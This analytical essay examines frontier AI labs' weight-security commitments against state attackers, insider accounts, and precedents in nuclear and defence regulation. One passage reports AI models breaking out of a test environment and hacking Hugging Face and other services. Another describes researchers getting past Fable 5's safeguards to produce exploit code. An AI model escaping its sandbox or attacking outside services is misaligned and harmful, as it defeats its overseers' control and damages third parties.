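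However, Anthropic has also linked distillation to weight theft. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, the company expects weight security to get harder because stealing weights becomes more attractive as it closes easier routes such as distillation, it keeps adding computing sites with uneven security, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. In the reviewed report, Anthropic again excluded nation-state attackers with novel methods and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them.

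Anthropic's September 2026 *Threat Intelligence Report* raises a problem for any standard that separates states from everyone else. The report covers misuse of Claude, including cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reports that Anthropic found AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

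If that is right, the group of about ten highly capable non-state attackers that ASL-3 excludes will grow, unless the standard is strengthened to stop criminals who are as skilled as spies. States would still have legal cover and access to communications networks, but a lab could no longer assume it was safe to ignore state-level hacking techniques just because no state wanted its model.

### Inconsistent, candid or asking for help?

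A lab can predict an attack without promising to stop it and still be consistent. In terms of the earlier inequality, its warning is about *p*, the chance of theft under present defences, and its promise depends on how far it could lower *p* and at what cost. A lab would be inconsistent if it warned legislators about foreign spies while telling customers that its weights were safe from everyone, or if it left theft by states out of its estimate of the total risk from its models.

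Two reviewers judge Anthropic differently, but their views are compatible because one concerns disclosure and the other protection. The rud.is review counts the explicit exclusion of states among the useful parts of the August report, because it is a specific claim about a real gap. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company still takes only ASL-3 precautions, although the theft of its best internal model would be extremely bad.

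This kind of openness also carries little risk, because it protects a lab from being accused, under laws such as SB 53, of breaking a promise to stop spies. Some customers may trust the lab less, but it can limit the damage by adding, as Anthropic did, that its competitors are no better. Thiergart's May 2025 estimate supports that claim. She thought most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

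The requests for public help also look reasonable. Anthropic's 2025 proposals asked for things that only a government could supply, since a company can't grant its own staff security clearances or collect intelligence on foreign agencies. The proposals did not ask taxpayers to pay for guarding Anthropic's model weights.

A government could learn more about the labs' motives by offering money or other benefits. Thiergart suggested linking cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to a lab's security level. If labs that call SL4 impractical promised it soon after being offered cheap power, cost would have been the real obstacle. If they still refused, their concerns about feasibility or lost research time would be more believable.

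### Smaller promises and larger efforts

Anthropic weakened its commitments about state attackers in several steps between 2023 and 2026. In its first policy, it aimed to make theft expensive for states. Later versions excluded states, and then more insiders, from the attackers it committed to defend against. The 2026 version moved state-level security to a list of recommendations for the industry.

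Two of these changes came when the commitments looked likely to apply soon. The insider exclusion came eight days before the first ASL-3 model. The 2026 rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. The stricter security requirements applied at higher thresholds that were further away, which makes the timing of the rewrite less suspicious.

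Anthropic never justified these changes by arguing that states had lost interest in its models. Its warnings about foreign attackers became more detailed while it promised less. Most likely, security costs and the risk of falling behind competitors influenced what Anthropic was willing to promise but not how it publicly described the threat. This matches the earlier prediction that costs would affect what frontier labs do about security more than what they say about spies.

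But Anthropic also spent more on security during this period. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in early April 2026, partly because its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. At the earlier assumption of $1 million per person per year, three months of those engineers' time would cost about $38 million, and the delayed products may have cost much more.

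A company that wanted only to save money would not have done this. Anthropic may have become less willing to promise a result because it had learned how difficult the work was. Promising to stop a state also carries a risk that spending on security doesn't, because a company that can't keep the promise has to pause or admit failure.

Anthropic's experiments with stricter security are also relevant to the missing figure for lost productivity. *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company planned a small copy of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, and set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for a first analysis of costs and timelines. In early May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements, and said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

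By October, however, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This progress suggests that a lab's estimate of what is feasible can change within months once engineers try to build it. It doesn't refute the doubts Anthropic expressed in May, because running a finished model is easier to isolate than research. Anthropic did little on the physical side of the project, and its October update gave no figure for the lost productivity.

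Google DeepMind raised its lowest recommendation from SL2 to SL2+ in April 2026, so not all the labs weakened their commitments as models improved. OpenAI, Meta and xAI had promised too little about state attackers to retreat very far. Ranking the labs by broken or weakened promises would reward companies for being vague from the start. It would also put Anthropic near the bottom, partly because Anthropic had promised more and publishes a record of its changes.

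Anthropic's timetable is a better reason for concern. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and its own recommendations would call for SL4 at that point. It aims to finish a "strong majority" of its current list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

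## Accounts from inside the labs and how they have acted

How a lab's managers respond to a real break-in is better evidence of how seriously they take the threat than a security policy describing the thieves they plan to stop. A hacker broke into OpenAI in early 2023, and the public learned of it more than a year later from a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

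### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to two unnamed people familiar with the incident, the executives saw no need to announce it because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also did not consider it a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government.

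A lack of known ties to a state is weak evidence that an intruder doesn't work for one, since a spy would try to hide such ties. If a company starts with a 30% suspicion that an intruder works for a state, and its investigators can find the link in only a quarter of such cases, finding no link should lower the suspicion only to about 24%. A confidential report would have let the FBI compare the intrusion with others and would have cost almost nothing relative to SL4, so security costs are an unlikely reason for the silence. Fear of embarrassment or honest confidence in the company's own investigation would explain it better.

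Some people in the industry also thought at the time that a theft would do little harm. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else had her company's latest technology. This irrelevance objection was reasonable then, because studies by several labs had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. It had stopped being reasonable less than two years later, when Anthropic was moving engineers to security partly because its Mythos model might attract well-resourced attackers.

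### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. In a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He also said HR gave him a formal warning after he went to the board. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

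Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at the technology news site The Information, wrote that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. NDTV quotes him as saying that OpenAI made it explicit that the security memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". Office politics may also have played a part, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

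Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the memo, OpenAI's leaders may not have doubted the threat. He says they were very unhappy that he had shared it with the board, so they may have objected mostly to an employee going over their heads. But a reprimand can still distort a company's view of the threat. If colleagues learn that writing memos about spies gets people into trouble, they will write fewer of them, and leaders will hear less concern than their staff feel.

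Aschenbrenner later turned his published essay on the future of AI into an investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). He now gains if investors share his view of AI's importance, which is a reason to be careful with his later claims. There is less reason to doubt the memo, which predates the fund and, by his account, led to him receiving a warning.

### What staff told Gladstone AI

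Most other insiders who have complained about lab security have done so anonymously. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, collected many of their accounts. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the two brothers who run Gladstone (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and data centre builders. The brothers don't say how many of these people worked at labs. They had earlier carried out an investigation in coordination with the State Department, and they described some of its findings to The Washington Times (2024).

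Former insiders blamed poor controls at many labs on "a cultural bias towards speed over security". Some told the brothers that executives had shut down researchers' calls for better protection. Several researchers thought security had improved somewhat over the previous year but still could not withstand an attack by a state. Some sources for the brothers' more specific claims had much more direct knowledge than others.

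| Claim | Who made it | How the person knew |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw gave users access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model, and another let any employee copy weights out undetected; both went unaddressed for months | A former OpenAI researcher | Knew of the first while at OpenAI; learned of the second after security testers had found it |
| States were regularly stealing the weights of leading models | Unnamed lab insiders | Not explained |
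| OpenAI's leaders expect Chinese espionage and accept it | A former OpenAI researcher | His own guess |
| A lab had no concern about Chinese theft, because no similar model had appeared in China | A lab's security official | Told a colleague; an insider passed it on to Gladstone |

The claim about the two unfixed flaws is the most useful of these because it concerns something managers did. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said it was unclear what the claims referred to but that they "appear outdated", which isn't a denial that the flaws existed. Fixing two known flaws should cost far less than building SL4, so a delay of months would suggest that security was a low priority, not that OpenAI couldn't afford it. That wouldn't follow if the fixes would have cut off access that researchers relied on, but the published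 description is too heavily redacted to tell whether they would have.

Harris and Harris think most lab executives sincerely underestimate state espionage. In a footnote, they printed an objection from a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the company's leaders knew that China had probably penetrated it. He thought they expected the government to do no more than "slap them on the wrist", and expected stronger security to make them fall behind in the race to build AGI. Few people from inside a lab have so directly attributed weak security to fear of falling behind, but he stressed that he was guessing. His account also describes leaders neglecting the threat rather than denying it.

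The security official's remark is threat denial, at least about that official's own lab. The reasoning is poor, because a state that had stolen a model could use it quietly instead of entering it in public rankings. The remark is also surprising, since the experiments on assigned roles suggest that security staff would overestimate the threat. But someone whose job is to prevent thefts also has a reason to believe that none has happened. The story passed through at least three people before it reached the newspaper, so the official may have given a more careful answer whose qualifications were dropped in the retelling.

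Proof that states regularly steal model weights would settle much of the argument about whether they would try. Harris and Harris say that later events justified the insiders' concerns, but their examples are phishing attempts against OpenAI employees, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, thefts of training data, and intrusions at Microsoft and broadband companies. None of these is a theft of model weights, so the claim that states regularly steal them remains an allegation.

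Anonymity lets employees speak without fear of punishment, but it makes their accounts hard to count. Readers can't tell whether the former OpenAI researchers are one person or several, or whether Aschenbrenner is one of them, so two accounts that seem to confirm each other may come from the same source. People who agree to talk to investigators are also probably less satisfied with their lab's security than those who don't.

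The brothers have their own policy aims. They want the National Security Agency to work directly with every frontier lab and the government to start preparing secure facilities in case it decides to build superintelligence. Perrigo notes that they don't argue for or against such a project. But a firm that advises the government on AI security, as Gladstone does, benefits when officials are worried. The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's earlier assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views.

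However, readers don't have to trust the insiders to accept their main conclusion that security is weak. RAND and Thiergart reached similar conclusions, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a separate think tank, also finds that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The insiders' testimony is more valuable for what it suggests about how managers treated warnings, which is also the part outsiders find hardest to check.

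### When the labs spent more on security

OpenAI had tightened its security considerably by mid-2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had introduced "tenting", which allows only people cleared for a project to discuss it or see its code and data. It had also installed fingerprint scanners, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems. It vetted staff more closely and hired Dane Stuckey, a former head of security at Palantir, to run information security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, had joined its board in 2024.

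The changes made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times, but over time more people got access to just the parts they needed. A lab that measured the slowdown in the first few months would therefore probably overestimate the long-term slowdown.

If the economic account is right, a lab will spend more on security when it sees a threat to its own property, and the timing at OpenAI partly fits. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says OpenAI's security work began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. But OpenAI had already used tenting for its o1 model in 2024, so DeepSeek can't have been the only cause.

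The measures are also poorly suited to preventing distillation, since fingerprint scanners don't stop a rival from questioning a model through the public service. DeepSeek may have made OpenAI's leaders more worried about Chinese competitors in general, or given its security staff a better argument for things they already wanted. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was "investing heavily" in security and was not responding to any specific breach. OpenAI didn't give a figure with that statement, so outsiders have to judge the effort by the measures.

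AI developers may also talk about security threats to attract customers. In a description of its security for partner governments, OpenAI promises to keep investing in protection against insiders, compromised suppliers and advanced cyberattacks. A government choosing an AI supplier will want to hear this whether or not OpenAI fears for its own secrets.

Other labs' behaviour also fits the economic account, but it fits a more public-spirited one too. Google DeepMind told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because of how China might use it. Publishing less also keeps ideas from American competitors. Anthropic protected its own property by moving engineers to security, but theft of a more capable model would also have been more dangerous to everyone else. As a lab's models improve, its selfish and public-spirited reasons for security usually both get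 stronger. A lab would have strong public-spirited reasons but weak selfish ones if the danger fell almost entirely on outsiders, as in Nevo's backdoor example.

OpenAI's most disruptive security decision came after its own models, not a foreign spy, harmed other companies. In July 2026 the models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A significant number of other research workloads were also waiting until they could meet a tougher security standard.

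If the two-week pause affected a tenth of the $10 billion annual research budget assumed earlier, it cost about $38 million, not counting the work that remained on hold. OpenAI was evidently willing to give up research time for security once it thought the danger was serious enough. But it was publicly known that OpenAI's models had caused the incident, so the company's reputation was at stake even though the victims were outsiders. A secret theft of weights would put a lab under much less pressure to stop work.

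### The order that took two models offline

A US government order in June 2026 is the clearest example of how expensive a security order can be. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

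Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June the government approved limited access to Mythos. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies received it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to the department's letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for a "deemed export", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country.

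The reported trigger was a way around Fable's safeguards, not a theft of weights. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The episode therefore provides little evidence about the cost of keeping spies away from the weights, but it shows how costly a broad rule about foreign access can be.

Being offline for 18 days would have cost Anthropic about $50 million for every $1 billion a year that the two models earned, or less if customers switched to its other models. If they earned $2 billion a year, the loss would have equalled the annual cost of the SL4 team in the earlier estimate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order might put investors off Anthropic's planned stock market listing. At the company's latest valuation of $965 billion, a 1% fall would have cost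 its existing investors nearly $10 billion.

Anthropic also took on continuing costs. It promised the government early access to some new models, along with staff time and computing power for testing. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests more often. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own nationality checks.

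With so much at stake, Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the danger. On 12 June it argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. This argument is close to the irrelevance objection, and the evidence mostly supports it. By 30 June Anthropic had named eight other models that could produce the same exploit demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives had signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior government official blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns.

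Anthropic's first statement was a little more reassuring than its later one. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known flaws, and it didn't mention the exploit code that it acknowledged on 30 June. The omission may be innocent, because Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After the controls ended, it still called the bypass minor, even though saying so could no longer help it get the models back. It also still described Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the order didn't lead it to play down the wider danger.

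Labs may still conclude that warning people about their own models is risky. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Others thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. If so, a lab on better terms with officials would have less to fear.

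Admitting a problem with spies carries the same risk. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad. If a lab disclosed that a foreign service had recruited one of its employees, officials might bar all its foreign staff from its best models, as they briefly did in June. Losing that much research talent could hurt a lab far more than paying for the SL4 team would. This gives a lab a reason to keep quiet about espionage even if it can easily afford to defend against it.

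A lab could also oppose such a ban for honest security reasons. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the June order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. They would take their knowledge with them, which limits on copying weights would not prevent.

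## How the nuclear and defence industries contested the attackers they must stop

AI developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves which attackers to plan for, whereas the government tells nuclear power companies and defence contractors what protection they need. Both industries have disputed these requirements, and more of that argument is on record than it is for AI. For nuclear power, government auditors could compare the threat that analysts first described with the industry's response and the regulator's final requirements.

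### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, writes a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. It specifies their number, training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and the help they might get from an employee. The exact figures are secret. The NRC issued the first version in the late 1970s, added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, and revised the description again in April 2003 because of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

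The design basis threat resembles one of RAND's attacker categories, but it is binding, and the NRC tests whether plants can defend against it. In a "force-on-force" inspection, mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. They normally use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. When the NRC leaves out a weapon, a plant's owner doesn't have to buy a defence against it and the plant can't fail a test for lacking one.

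According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC defined the 2003 version of its design basis threat as "the largest reasonable threat" that a private security force should have to defend against under existing law. This definition combines a judgement about what attackers can do with one about what a company should have to do, so it doesn't describe the worst possible attack. If the NRC left a weapon out, an outsider can't tell whether it thought terrorists wouldn't use the weapon or thought that stopping it was somebody else's job.

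Operators also have an exemption for the most powerful attackers. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), they need not provide protection specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether "a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor adopted the rule in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. A separate set of licensing rules contains the same exemption, according to CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, a copy of the federal code from May 2026.

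The exemption writes into law the objection that defending against some attackers is the government's responsibility. Its limits are unclear, because al-Qaeda is an enemy of the United States but not a government. In 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which turned the 2003 changes into a general regulation, explains that the exemption was mainly for attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out, and that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on their nationality or sponsor.

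### What changed between January and April 2003

In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat that plants must defend against. Its auditors read the NRC's internal analyses and voting records and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had made the decision.

The NRC's threat analysts began with intelligence reports. For each weapon or tactic, they asked which groups had used it, where and how often, whether it was for sale on the open or black market, and how well guarded the targets had been. In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to power companies, state governments, other federal agencies and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group. It asked the industry what a private force could reasonably defend against and what the defences would cost.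 The analysts revised the draft as comments came in, and the commissioners voted on the revised version in April.

| Part of the threat | NEI's objection | What the analysts recommended in April | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely; police would probably detect it; some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | The smaller bomb that NEI had proposed | Accepted |
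| Weapons | One would make plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year | Dropped several, but kept one that NEI opposed | Dropped two more, including that one |
| Violent employee helping the attackers | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but said that screening employees could make this less likely |
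| Number of attackers | None reported | More than before | Accepted |
| Weight each attacker could carry | None reported | A limit based on how fast attackers need to move | A lower limit |

NEI used four of the five objections against this draft. It called the large vehicle bomb improbable (threat denial) and said that some sites had no room to defend against it (infeasibility). It objected to the cost of several defences. It also argued that some of the weapons, and the larger bomb, indicated an enemy of the United States, which would make defending against them the government's responsibility.

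By contrast, the public letters against SB 1047 did not deny that states would steal model weights. NEI was commenting on a draft that the public couldn't see, so it had less reason to worry about seeming complacent. The NRC had also asked for comments on particular attacks, whereas critics of SB 1047 could write about whatever bothered them most. Either difference could explain the contrast, and these differences make the AI companies' public letters a less reliable guide to what they might tell a regulator in confidence.

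NEI had a reasonable case on the vehicle bomb. Officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy told GAO that most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than even the reduced size. The lack of land was a separate problem, and one commissioner suggested keeping the larger bomb in the official threat while exempting plants that couldn't defend against it. That would have let the NRC acknowledge those plants' difficulty without lowering its estimate of what terrorists might do.

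The case for dropping the last two weapons was weaker. The analysts reported that authorities had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. In its summary of the decision, the commission gave no reason for removing them. One commissioner said in his written vote that they were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that terrorists were becoming more likely to use them, but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope. A commissioner who wanted to keep both told GAO he supported including one because he thought plants could afford to defend against it.

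### Did cost shape the threat assessment?

GAO called the NRC's process generally logical and well defined. But it concluded that the way the NRC consulted the industry "created the appearance" that changes depended on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against rather than on the terrorist threat. GAO added that the analysts had made changes recommended by the industry even though the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis and several levels of internal review.

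GAO raised the possibility of improper influence but did not say it had proved any. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. She told Congress that the review detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the regulator.

A comparison with the Department of Energy supports the suspicion. The department guards comparable sites and used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, but its description of the threat included weapons that the NRC had left out. The department's sites run on public money, so only the NRC had to consider a private company's costs. That makes the comparison close to an ideal test, except that the version of the department's description GAO used dated from October 2004, a year and a half after the NRC's, and new intelligence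 may have arrived in between.

The NRC's analysts also recommended some of the dropped weapons for the list for sites that store nuclear bomb material, so they evidently believed that terrorists could get these weapons. The NRC could still have been honest in leaving them off the power plant list, because it thought that stealing bomb material takes a more capable group than sabotaging a reactor. Unlike saboteurs who are willing to die, thieves also have to fight their way out.

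Other decisions don't fit the idea that the analysts were protecting the industry's budget. They kept the violent employee as a threat, though it was the most expensive item for which GAO reports NEI's cost estimates. At $5 million a year for each of 65 sites, the extra staff alone would have cost $325 million a year. By comparison, NEI put the cost of all security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 at $1.2 billion. The analysts also kept, over NEI's objection, a weapon that terrorists had used worldwide since the 1970s.

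The industry therefore seems to have had more success persuading the analysts where the evidence was thin. We would expect this from self-serving bias, but also if the industry was right about the doubtful cases. The commissioners are harder to defend, because they removed weapons for which GAO thought the analysts had strong evidence.

### The regulator's reply

In its reply to GAO, the NRC said it had deliberately collected comments while analysing intelligence, because it wanted to strengthen security quickly after the 2001 attacks. It said it had since returned to its normal practice of drafting changes before asking for comments. It also rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". GAO had wanted explicit criteria for deciding which attackers were too much for a private force, but the NRC thought detailed criteria would restrict its judgement.

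GAO later reported that the NRC had acted on its recommendations. The NRC's threat analysts now give senior managers their initial assessment before they take part in collecting outside comments, and a different branch is the first to evaluate those comments. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement cheaply. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, for example, the new Under Secretary could have one office estimate what foreign intelligence services will do and another discuss costs with the labs.

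The recommendation on criteria was a less convincing success. GAO counted it as implemented because the 2007 regulation clarified the origin of the enemy exemption. But in the same document, the NRC said that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive" and that a fixed boundary between companies' duties and the government's was neither possible nor desirable. The main reason it gave for limiting the threat companies must defend against was that private guards can't legally use the most powerful weapons and defensive systems.

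The NRC also agreed with critics in 2007 that it may not legally consider cost when deciding what counts as adequate protection, and insisted that it had not considered cost when defining the threat in that year's rulemaking. This is hard to reconcile with 2003, when it asked the industry for cost estimates and at least one commissioner treated affordability as a reason for his vote. The 2007 regulation imposed requirements similar to those of 2003, so it may have kept omissions that cost had influenced.

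Forbidding a regulator to consider cost may encourage companies to play down threats. A company that can't win by arguing that a defence is too expensive has more reason to argue that the attack is unlikely, or that stopping the attacker is the military's job. If the law lets the regulator weigh cost, the company can state its real objection without disputing the threat.

About 900 individuals and 13 citizen groups commented on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 regulation, compared with two industry groups and one utility. Some commenters wanted plants to prepare for as many as 19 attackers, the number who took part in the 2001 attacks. The commission kept its approach, and its *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) records that four commissioners approved the regulation and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disagreed with part of it. Public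 Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in a court brief that the official threat should not depend on what a private force can reasonably be expected to stop.

### Defence contractors and advanced persistent threats

Defence contractors hold unclassified but sensitive information, such as technical drawings, that foreign intelligence services want. The Department of Defense set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check that contractors protect it. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published* says that protection should match the risk from cyber threats, "including advanced persistent threats". SB 1047's security clause uses the same term, but for defence contractors the government also specifies the defences.

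CMMC has three levels. Level 1 requires basic precautions for ordinary contract information, and companies assess themselves. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses a longer list of controls from the government's standards institute, NIST. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or hires an outside assessor. Level 3 adds controls from a second NIST list, written to counter advanced persistent threats. Because a skilled intruder may get in anyway, these controls are meant to limit the damage as well as prevent the break-in. Government assessors check Level 3.

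Official estimates of assessment costs vary little with company size. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon expected a Level 1 self-assessment to cost a small company nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. The proposed rule, as quoted by Jivoo, put the cost of an outside Level 2 certification at about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one. That would be more than 5% of yearly revenue for a small company with $2 million in sales, but about 0.006% for a larger one with $2 billion. RAND's minimum team sizes would put small AI labs at a similar disadvantage.

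These figures leave out the cost of the Level 1 and Level 2 controls themselves. The Pentagon reasoned that earlier rules had required contractors to have these controls, in most cases by the end of 2017, so companies should already have paid for them. It did count engineering costs for Level 3, because no earlier rule had required the enhanced controls.

Small companies and their advocates expected much higher costs. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that represents small firms' interests, put the cost of third-party certification at up to $593,800 per small firm (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026), more than five times the Pentagon's figure. The two estimates may not cover the same things, and the SBA's is an upper limit. Part of the gap could also come from companies that never installed the controls and would have to pay for them before an assessment. If so, the high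 estimate is partly evidence that contractors did not keep their earlier promises when nobody checked.

Officials and reporters describe contractors complaining about money and paperwork, which fits the disproportion objection. They don't describe any contractor claiming that foreign spies aren't interested in American weapons. Contractors would have had trouble making that claim to the Pentagon, because it knows more about the spies than they do.

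### How the Pentagon retreated

The Pentagon made concessions from early on. It cut the original five levels to three to simplify the programme for small and medium-sized companies. It also planned to introduce the requirements in four phases over three years, partly to limit the financial impact on small firms, according to *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025). The first phase, mostly self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* gives the official estimate that the programme would affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small.

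On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was due to make outside certification a widespread requirement four months later. Government research had suggested that this phase would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed compliance costs and "unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

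The suspension went beyond small firms at Level 2, as officials also had to remove Level 3 assessments by government staff from new solicitations (Byte Back, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and government-led checks against the ordinary NIST list, not the enhanced one. Complaints that were mostly about small companies therefore also stopped the Pentagon from demanding outside proof of the controls meant for state-backed intruders.

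Officials said that the pause would not reduce cybersecurity, and Davies stressed in September that cybersecurity remained critical because of threats from advanced AI. As the frontier labs did with their safety policies, officials changed the requirement because of cost without describing the attackers as less dangerous.

By then the Pentagon had more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments. Davies said over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A company that had already paid for certification had a reason to oppose the pause, since it would lose an advantage over rivals that hadn't paid. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, also argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes,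 according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Many contractors have kept working towards certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity company, in which most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin does business in this field, and companies that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than those that don't. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every contractor found the cost unbearable.

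### Do forecasts of compliance costs run high?

If companies exaggerate what rules will cost, forecasts should usually be too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

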